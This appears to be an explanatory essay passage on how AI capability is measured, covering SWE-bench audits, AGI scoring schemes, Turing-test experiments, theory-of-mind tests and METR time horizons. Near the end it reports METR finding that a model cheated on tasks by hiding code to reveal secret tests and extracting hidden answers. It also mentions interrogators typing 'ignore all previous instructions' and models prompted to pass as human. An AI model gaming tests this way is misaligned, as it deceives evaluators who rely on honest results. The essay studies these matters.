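A benchmark can also give the wrong result because some of its problems are faulty. SWE-bench Verified, for example, measures whether AI can fix real software bugs. It runs tests on each proposed fix, and a badly written test may reject a fix that works.

OpenAI released an audit of this benchmark in February 2026. It examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score only about 84%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores.

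Small differences between models mean little on such a test. In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a reported score of 80.9% and GPT-5.2 had 80.0%. That gap is four or five problems, far fewer than the number with faulty tests. A model could also gain an advantage by remembering the particular fix that a faulty test expects.

Published scores can also change without a new model. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra and found that five figures had changed. Astra's listed rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy criticise repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves, which they call "benchmaxxing".

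The changes don't prove that OpenAI did this. Some of them favoured Anthropic's models, and OpenAI says that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a release, because the model version, harness and grading may not be final. He suggests requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

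## Scoring AI against human cognitive abilities

A puzzle-game benchmark such as ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of what people can do. Human intelligence also includes memory, knowledge, hearing and much else, so some researchers try to test AI on all the abilities in psychologists' lists. The best-known result of this approach is GPT-5's score of 57%, where 100% means AGI.

### How psychologists map human abilities

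Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, history, solving mazes and mentally rotating shapes. People with large vocabularies tend to know more history, and people who are good at mazes tend to be good at rotating shapes. Scores on the first two tests also correlate positively with scores on the last two, but more weakly. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain such a pattern. Here, they might be knowledge, visual processing, and a general ability that helps with all four tests.

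The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, combines the results of over a century of such analyses. It arranges abilities in three layers. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version by Kevin McGrew with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. For example, visual processing is a broad ability, and scanning a maze for the way out is a narrow one. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory to some extent, though some psychologists criticize it.

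Hendrycks and colleagues, who include McGrew, built their ten components from the broad abilities, but split long-term memory into storing new information and retrieving stored information. Each component counts for 10% of the score, so long-term memory counts for 20%. GPT-5 scores 57%, but would score 61% if long-term memory were one of nine equally weighted components. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable.

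### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each component in the table is worth up to 10 points.

| Component | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
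| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Name as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
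| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

One version of the paper's abstract gives GPT-5 58%, and some later work uses that figure.

Some of the questions are harder for a machine than they look. One asks for the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in South Africa. Napoleon never fought there, so the right response is to point this out, and a model that describes the strategy is hallucinating. Another question tests visual reasoning by showing several flat patterns of squares and asking which one can't fold into a cube. GPT-5 got no points for avoiding hallucinations or for visual reasoning.

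GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Tasks with images or sound accounted for 12 of those points, and reasoning and mathematics for another 13. Hendrycks and colleagues treat GPT-4 as unable to process images or sound, so it received no points for vision or hearing and missed most of the points for working memory.

The score for long-term memory storage remained at zero. In a typical question, the model must summarise the ending of a novel draft that the user showed it the day before. Developers get around this weakness by putting more material in the context, and they use web search to make up for unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long contexts are not enough for work that builds on weeks of experience, and that search is no substitute for a memory that the system keeps updating. But their questions test recall,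 so an agent with good notes could answer many of them. A current agent would probably score above zero if the grader allowed notes, since agents with notes improved in several of the experiments on learning from experience.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, and a person then judges whether a system can do them. The total therefore does not come from a standard test that anyone can rerun, and they acknowledge that different people could arrive at different scores. Relying on judgment lets graders use new questions when old ones appear in training data, but it makes a difference of a few points hard to interpret.

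The scale also lacks a measured human score. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* treats 100% as the human level, but according to Hendrycks and colleagues it represents someone who has mastered everything the tests cover, which takes more than a university degree. Many graduates would lose points on calculus or on recognising musical errors, so GPT-5's score of 57% does not mean it had 57% of an ordinary person's abilities.

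### How the averaging rule changes the result

The total is the arithmetic mean of the ten component scores, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total of 90% could hide a complete lack of long-term memory storage and recommend reporting all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way of combining the scores. It uses a family of averages:

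M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

Each s is a component score between 0 and 1. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest components. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is stricter still. The next table shows how the overall score of a system with nine perfect components changes as the tenth improves.

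| Tenth component | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 63% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% | 91% |

The coherence-based measure averages M(p) over all p from −1 to 1, giving 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. Fourati argues that this measure is more accurate because human abilities depend on each other. For instance, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory.

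The principle is reasonable, but the figure of 24% depends heavily on how Fourati handles component scores of zero. A single zero would make M(p) zero for every p of 0 or below, so Fourati replaces zeros with one in a million. This makes GPT-5's geometric mean 16% rather than 0%. If the replacement were 1%, GPT-5's score on the coherence-based measure would rise to about 36%. The original component scores are in steps of 10%, which is far too coarse to distinguish an ability of one in a million from one of 1%.

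Fourati also supports the measure by comparing its scores with results on other benchmarks. It gives GPT-5 24%, which is closer than 58% to the 10% and 18% that two versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2. It gives GPT-4 7%, close to the 6% that model scored on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 had reached 90% by July 2026.

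The averaging rule affects how close a system seems to AGI, but not whether it qualifies under this definition, which requires 100%. Each of these averages reaches 100% only if all ten components do. If the threshold were lower, the rule could also affect which systems qualify. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, forecasts when a model will score at least 95%. With an arithmetic mean, a model could reach 95% with only half marks for long-term memory storage.

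### Google DeepMind's framework

Burnell and colleagues criticise existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, citing the AGI score as an example, for covering too little of human cognition and for lacking solid comparisons with people. Their own framework draws on neuroscience and other research on cognition as well as on correlations between test scores. Eight of its ten faculties are basic:

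- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back a hasty response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues would measure speed on every task, but they leave it off the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections.

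In this procedure, evaluators first test the system on many private tasks for each faculty, in varied formats, and an independent party checks the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty.

Comparing a system's score with the distribution of human scores can change how good it looks. For example, if almost everyone gets between 95% and 100% on a test of recognising everyday objects, a model's raw score of 90% looks almost human, but the model has done worse than nearly everyone.

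Requiring a system to beat the human median on all ten faculties can also be a stricter test than it appears. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (0.5¹⁰) would pass. The true share is larger because people who are good at one tend to be good at others, but many competent adults would still fall below the median on at least one. A system that falls below the median on one faculty may therefore be no less general than they are. A score far below almost everyone's would be much better evidence of a gap.

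So far the framework is a plan for measurement. The profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems, and Burnell and colleagues say that good tests are scarce for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, Google DeepMind announced a contest to find new tests on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. The contest covered those four faculties and executive functions, according to *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* by zxsimon, who won the executive-functions prize with a partner.

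The older scheme also lacks scores for current systems. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for their definition still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, also relied on their original table. The 57% is therefore out of date as an estimate of the best systems' abilities. GPT-5 got only half the points for induction, the skill of finding the rule behind a set of examples, and newer models are much better at puzzles that require it.

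### Vision and spatial reasoning

GPT-5 did worst on visual tasks that required more than recognising what was in a picture. It got two of four points for perception and two of three for generating images, but none for visual reasoning or for scanning a complex scene. The visual-reasoning tasks include matching a shape to a rotated copy of itself and reading a value off a chart.

MindCube, a test by researchers at several American universities, measures a related ability. Test-takers see a few pictures of a scene from different viewpoints and answer multiple-choice questions about where things are, including things hidden from view, or how the scene would look after the viewer moved. The test has 21,154 questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that people score about 95% and leading models score far lower. People answered only a subset of the questions,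 so the scores are not strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a large gap.

A model could fail such questions because it can't reason about space or because it doesn't see the picture accurately enough. ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("General AI is coming in 2028") reports that the researchers who created the AGI score suspected the second cause. They noted that GPT-5 reasoned at close to human level on text problems, but much less well when it had to find a rule in images.

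One test is to give a model the same puzzle as a picture and as text. If it solves only the text version, its weakness is probably in processing images. This works well for coloured grids, which are easy to write as rows of numbers. It works less well for cube-folding puzzles, because a written description may remove some of the need to imagine the shape.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on the job. A person who edits contracts rarely has to rotate shapes, but an agent that operates a computer has to understand screens and diagrams. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a dashboard that ranks models separately on text and vision, so good results on text can't hide poor ones on images.

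### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

The main objection to both schemes is about construct validity. Psychologists have decades of evidence that their tests measure certain abilities in people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that this evidence can't show that adapted versions of the tests measure the same abilities in machines, or that the same score means the same thing for systems built differently.

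The working-memory task in the first table illustrates the problem. The test-taker has to add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and reverse it. A person who only hears the numbers must hold them in mind while reordering them, which uses the same limited capacity as following a complicated argument. A language model can refer back to the list in its context, much like a person with the numbers on paper. Success on the task is therefore weaker evidence that the model can follow a complicated argument than it would be for a person who only heard the numbers.

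Scoring AI against human abilities is also difficult because those abilities tend to go together in people but may not in a machine. GPT-5 gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. A person who knows calculus must have been able to form lasting memories while learning it, whereas GPT-5 learned its mathematics in training and the model has been fixed since.

Hendrycks and colleagues cite research that found many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computation used in pre-training. Abilities are therefore correlated with each other to some extent across models, but this may only mean that larger models are better at most things. Similarly, children's shoe sizes and vocabularies increase together because both increase with age, but shoe size is not a measure of vocabulary.

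The better defence of the AGI score is that it relies less on correlations between abilities than an ordinary intelligence test does. Hendrycks and colleagues want to test each ability directly rather than infer, for example, a system's memory from its mathematics. They also treat their example questions as illustrations, so a system has to handle the whole type of task, including reworded questions. Burnell and colleagues judge only what a system accomplishes, so a model may reread a list that a person would have to remember, as long as it can do everything for which people need that kind of memory.

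This answers part of the objection well. An inventory of human abilities is a sensible way to look for gaps, and a system that can't remember yesterday's conversation lacks something people have, whatever the theory behind the test. Inferring an ability from a high score needs more support, because even a direct test samples only a few of the tasks that the ability covers. Concluding that the system can do the rest assumes that success on some tasks predicts success on the others, as it does in people.

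Researchers could check this assumption by testing whether the scores predict performance on other tasks. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that plans badly to struggle with long jobs, and one with poor social understanding to struggle in complex interactions with people, but they say studies have yet to show these links. If systems with high memory scores were no better at jobs lasting several weeks, the test would not be measuring the kind of memory those jobs require.

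## Experiments on human-like conversation and behaviour

A system can resemble a person in conversation and still lack abilities that people normally have. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points for storing new memories. Yet when people chatted by text with GPT-5 and with another person for 15 minutes, they picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time. A chat that short doesn't require remembering anything from the week before. These experiments measure how closely a system's behaviour resembles a person's, and identifying the ability or process behind that behaviour takes further evidence.

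### Turing's proposal

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He did not want to answer the question by studying how people use the word "think", which he compared to taking an opinion poll. He first described the game with only human players. A man and a woman answer an interrogator's written questions from another room. The man tries to pass for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

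The pass mark is therefore how well one person can imitate another. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, point out that the organisers of one well-known contest mistook this prediction for the pass mark. In 1952, Turing said it would take at least 100 years for a machine to pass.

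### A person and a machine side by side

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had each interrogator exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, on a split screen, for up to five minutes, and then say which was the human. The participants were 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played eight rounds, half as the interrogator and half as the human witness. A typical conversation had eight messages, so an interrogator usually sent only about four to each witness.

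A test in which the interrogator talks to both a person and a machine is harder for the machine than one in which the interrogator talks to a single partner and guesses what it is. This is because the interrogator can compare the machine with a real person and knows that exactly one of the two is a machine.

Some models received a minimal prompt saying that they were in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that they were human. The prompt included recent news and information about the game. Others were also told to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human, where 50% means they couldn't tell the two apart.

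| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | not tested |
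| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

A result near 50% could mean that the interrogators weren't paying attention, so Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that spots keywords and fills in stock replies by fixed rules. Interrogators picked it as the human in only 23% of the five-minute games, which suggests they could recognise a poor imitation.

With the persona, GPT-4.5 reached 73% across both groups, so interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the real person. This is possible because the game measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were right most often when they typed something bizarre or tried a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Ignorance was also one of the more reliable signs of a real person. The test can therefore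 count superior ability against a machine, since a model that showed everything it knew would give itself away.

### What the persona prompt adds

Without the persona, GPT-4.5 fell from 73% to 36%, and its score was not significantly better than ELIZA's in either group. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the model could already write like a convincing young person, but it didn't when told only to seem human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but are less able to work out what that takes.

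Some of the credit for the 73% therefore belongs to Jones and Bergen, who chose the persona after trying five prompts and seven models in a pilot study. They argue that every AI system needs instructions, and that a developer could train the same behaviour into the model's weights. This is a good answer to the objection that the model didn't really pass, but a claim about general intelligence also depends on who worked out the strategy.

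The comparison was also uneven because nobody coached the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. An experiment could test this by giving the human and AI witnesses the same instructions.

A newer model can apparently devise its own strategy when asked. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their planned experiment to ChatGPT 5.2 and asked it to write the prompt. ChatGPT's prompt described a Finn aged 18 to 35 who hesitates, forgets details and changes their mind a little, and told the model to avoid lists, balanced arguments and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

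Researchers ran the test in Finnish, expecting the model to fail because it has much less Finnish text to learn from than English, and everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. Each of 36 judges put questions to a person and the model, usually about five, and compared the answers. Of the judges, 17 correctly identified the model, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. With so few judges, their true accuracy could be about two-thirds, so the result is weaker evidence that the model seems human than the nearly even split suggests.

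In 23 assessments, a judge cited colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Only 2 of those assessments were right and 15 were wrong. Language had been the most reliable clue in earlier games where people imitated members of another social group, but here it misled the judges because they didn't expect a machine to write informally. If people come to expect informal writing from machines, the same model could start to fail.

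### Longer games and other judges

Temtsin and colleagues obtained the opposite result. They ran both versions of Turing's game at a university in New Zealand, with no time limit. GPT-4-Turbo fell far short of Turing's own standard for passing. Interrogators identified it in 36 of 37 games, but they were right in only 16 of 37 when a man imitated a woman.

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed in other experiments, but their own data give this little support. Their games with the computer lasted 14 minutes on average, and longer games did not produce significantly more correct answers. Jones and Bergen's 15-minute version gave interrogators more time than most of these games took, and GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 still passed. The model and the prompt are more likely explanations. Temtsin and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, and their prompt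 asked for formal language, whereas the successful persona used slang.

More time may still help judges a little. Llama 3.1 had the same persona in both of Jones and Bergen's experiments with Prolific participants, and its score fell from 65% in five-minute tests to 56% in fifteen-minute tests. But a difference of that size could easily be chance. Jones and Bergen would like to see tests of an hour or more.

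They also leave open whether experts in AI or psychology would do better. In their experiments, people who said they knew a lot about language models were no more accurate than others. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested another kind of expert, people who know the person being imitated. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had it imitate the researcher to friends and colleagues. When the system was compared with the real researcher, the judges picked the researcher in 13 of 20 rounds. When it was compared with a friend doing the same imitation, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither result differs reliably from guessing, so it is still unclear whether knowing someone helps people detect an imitation.

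Speech is harder to imitate than text, at least for the systems in *Human or Machine?* (2026). Judges correctly classified 84% of the spoken dialogues between a human and a machine. A system that passes as human in text may therefore still be recognised as a machine in a spoken conversation.

Software can also find differences that people miss. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. The original interrogators had judged 55% of these pairs correctly. GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies on how predictable text is to a language model, judged 89% correctly. The persona cut the interrogators' accuracy from 69% to 40% but made little difference to GPTZero's.

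The model's text differed from human text in ways that people didn't notice in conversation. GPTZero also missed some machine text, recognising ELIZA only 59% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 recognised it every time. A claim that an AI is indistinguishable from a person is incomplete unless it states who or what was judging and under what conditions.

Human judges are the right test for some purposes, such as assessing the risk of fraud, because fraudsters need to deceive people. A system that passes this test can stand in for a stranger in a short text conversation. The interrogators knew that one of their two partners was a machine, and people with no reason to suspect a machine will probably do worse at detecting one.

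### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe and want. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child taking the test has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know about the move. Children begin to get this right between about four and six.

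Michal Kosinski tested language models on variations of false-belief stories and concluded that the best models did about as well as nine-year-olds. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 later matched people on false-belief stories and did better than them at understanding irony. The review adds that GPT-4's training data probably included many of the published tests, so it might have memorized their wording.

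Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, made small changes to Kosinski's stories. The changes respected the basic principles of theory of mind, but the models failed on the changed stories. Some of the changes removed the false belief. In the story about Sally, for instance, one could make the basket and the box out of glass, so that when Sally comes back, she can see the marble in the box and will look there.

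Imagine 20 ordinary stories and 20 with glass containers. The table shows how many each way of answering would get right.

| Way of answering | Ordinary stories | Glass containers |
|---|---|---|
| Work out what Sally knows | 20 | 20 |
| Always name the first place | 20 | 0 |
| Always name the current place | 0 | 20 |
| Guess | about 10 | about 10 |

The altered stories, unlike the ordinary ones, can distinguish a model that understands Sally's belief from one that always names the first place. They also show why the pattern of errors matters as well as the score, because a model that guesses and one that always names the first place would both get at most half of the 40 answers wrong, but for different reasons.

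A model that fails an altered story may still have a theory of mind. It may have missed the word "glass", as a person in a hurry might, or mistaken the question for the familiar one. Researchers need to give people the same altered stories before concluding that only machines make this mistake.

These failures are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Ullman tested models from before 2023 or early that year, and GPT-4, which sometimes failed reworded versions of a harder test about what one character thinks another believes, is several generations old. Repeating Ullman's stories with a newer model would not be conclusive, because they have been public since 2023 and may be in its training data. A better test would use new alterations, some that remove the character's false belief and some that restore it. If the containers are glass but Sally comes back in the dark, she has a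 false belief again, and a model that has only learned to associate glass with the absence of a false belief will get the answer wrong.

### Predicting people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, trained a language model to predict what people would choose in psychology experiments. The data covered more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 tasks, according to Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted human choices better than the best specialised model for each task. By the time *Nature* published the work in 2025, the researchers had toned down an earlier claim that Centaur was the first true unified model of human cognition.

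A common score for such predictions is the negative log-likelihood, −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. A perfect prediction scores 0, and an even guess between two options scores 0.69. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports an average of 0.51 for Centaur on one experiment, the two-step task. That corresponds to giving the person's choice a probability of about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. People's choices are partly random, so no model could get close to 0.

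In the two-step task, a person's first choice usually leads to one of two places, and occasionally to the other. There the person makes a second choice, which may be rewarded. If a reward follows the unusual route, someone who repeats whatever was rewarded last time will make the same first choice again, while someone who thinks about the routes will switch, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the reward. Some people mostly use one strategy, some mostly use the other, and some mix the two.

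When Centaur played the task by itself, its runs showed a similar spread of strategies. This is better evidence of human-like behaviour than accurate predictions on average, since a model could predict fairly well by treating everyone as the same typical person. But the resemblance is still in outward behaviour. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on human choices, and it may reproduce the pattern of those choices through a different process from the one people use.

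Pirolli objects that Centaur leads towards a model of "behavior sans cognition". A theory of the mind should explain how people arrive at a choice, for example what they remember and how they weigh it. A tide table compiled from past records may be very accurate without mentioning the moon. Similarly, Centaur could be useful for forecasting an experiment's outcome without explaining it.

Some critics have also reported that Centaur can predict choices without using the task instructions. People need the instructions to know the goal of the task. A model with a record of someone's earlier choices may be able to predict the next one without them, because people have habits, such as returning to an option that has just rewarded them.

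To test whether Centaur uses the task instructions or relies only on patterns in people's habits, researchers can give it the same record of choices with the correct instructions, with none, and with instructions that reverse the goal. If Centaur uses the instructions, its predictions should get worse without them and change when the goal is reversed. The size of these changes matters more than whether Centaur still beats a specialised model, because it may be able to do that from people's habits alone.

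### Performance and competence

Performance is what a system does under particular conditions, while competence is the underlying ability, which should also show under other conditions. Performance can overstate competence, as when a model gets the story about Sally right by always naming the first place. By contrast, GPT-4.5's 36% with the minimal prompt understated how well it could imitate a person.

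Besides varying the test, researchers can look inside the model to tell competence from a shortcut. They can record the network's activity while it reads stories like Sally's and train a simple program, called a probe, to predict from that activity where Sally thinks the marble is. If the probe also works on new kinds of story, the network contains information about Sally's belief.

The network might contain this information without using it, so the researchers next change only the activity that represents Sally's belief. If the model now says that Sally will look in the other place, but still gives the marble's real location correctly, it probably uses a representation of her belief to answer. A change that disrupted all its answers would be much weaker evidence of this.

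Behavioural experiments can support a claim that a model is competent, but a claim that it works as people do would also require comparing its process with theirs. Outside researchers often can't make that comparison because companies keep the weights of most leading models private.

### Two ways to misjudge a fluent machine

People readily assume that fluent text comes from a mind. Researchers call this the ELIZA effect, after a program that followed simple rules but whose users attributed human qualities to it. The assumption used to be reliable, because until recently only people could hold a sensible conversation on an unfamiliar subject.

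Judges in Turing tests make some mistakes because of their beliefs about machines, not only because they are gullible. Several of Jones and Bergen's interrogators picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect from an AI. The Finnish judges made a similar mistake when they took informal language for a sign of a person.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss an ability because a machine achieves it in an unfamiliar way. The philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a machine with no intelligence could pass Turing's test by looking up stored replies to every possible conversation. This shows that, in principle, behaviour alone can't prove intelligence. But if there were only ten possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the machine would still need replies for 10²⁰ conversations. No real system can store that many, so a model that copes with conversations it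 has never seen must be doing something more general than looking up replies.

Segersven and Henttonen argue that calling success in the test mere mimicry understates how much competence fluent conversation requires. In earlier experiments, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it difficult to pass as majority Finns. Real competence can still have gaps, however. When Segersven and a colleague tested whether a language model could pass as a rock climber, it used the slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

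## Performance on long tasks and paid work

A system that passes as human in a 15-minute chat may still be unable to finish a day's work. Many jobs involve tasks that take hours or weeks, and we can only learn how often agents recover from their mistakes on such tasks by measuring it. One test suggests that the best agents can complete tasks that would take a person a week, while data from AI companies suggest that agents are reliable only on tasks of about 15 minutes. These figures are based on different tasks and standards of success.

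### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, expresses an AI's ability as a time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the AI completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

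1. METR pays people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Where METR has no reliable times, it relies mostly on experts' estimates.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program marks the attempts, and people review any that look like cheating.
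3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half.

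A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems doesn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could share the problems between them. A long debugging job is harder to share, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before.

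The human times are for people new to the project. METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already works on the project may need much less time.

### Succeeding half the time

A 50% success rate is too low for most unchecked work, so METR also reports the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for several models, using METR's data. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

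| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | at least 16 hours | about 4 hours |

The figure for Mythos Preview is a lower bound because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had then. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). The other values are also uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

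Opus 4.6's two horizons imply that b is about 0.6, which makes its curve quite flat. The formula then gives these lengths for other success rates:

| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 40% | 24 hours |
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes |
| 90% | 18 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The last row is an extrapolation and shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. But the table shows why an employer can't rely on a model with a 12-hour horizon enough to assign it 12-hour jobs without checking the work. It also shows that the model should still complete some tasks much longer than 12 hours.

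An agent that succeeds half the time can be useful if its work is easy to check, because the user can run it again when it fails. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of four attempts would succeed 94% of the time. In practice, agents tend to fail repeatedly on the same tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance on the mixed tasks was 50%, four attempts would raise its overall success rate from 50% to only about 65%.

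The gap between occasional and reliable success is also large on longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four of them reliably. The higher figure is more relevant to whether AI can ever do such a task, but the lower one matters more to someone about to depend on it.

### Three horizons for one model

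In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts.

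| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success is clearly wrong if the aim is to measure ability at the task. Counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might also have been able to solve the task without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data on several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable. METR adds that how the instructions are worded can affect how often a model cheats.

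Based on other benchmark scores and the general trend, METR believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A reader who saw only the largest of the three figures would have concluded that it was far ahead.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgment

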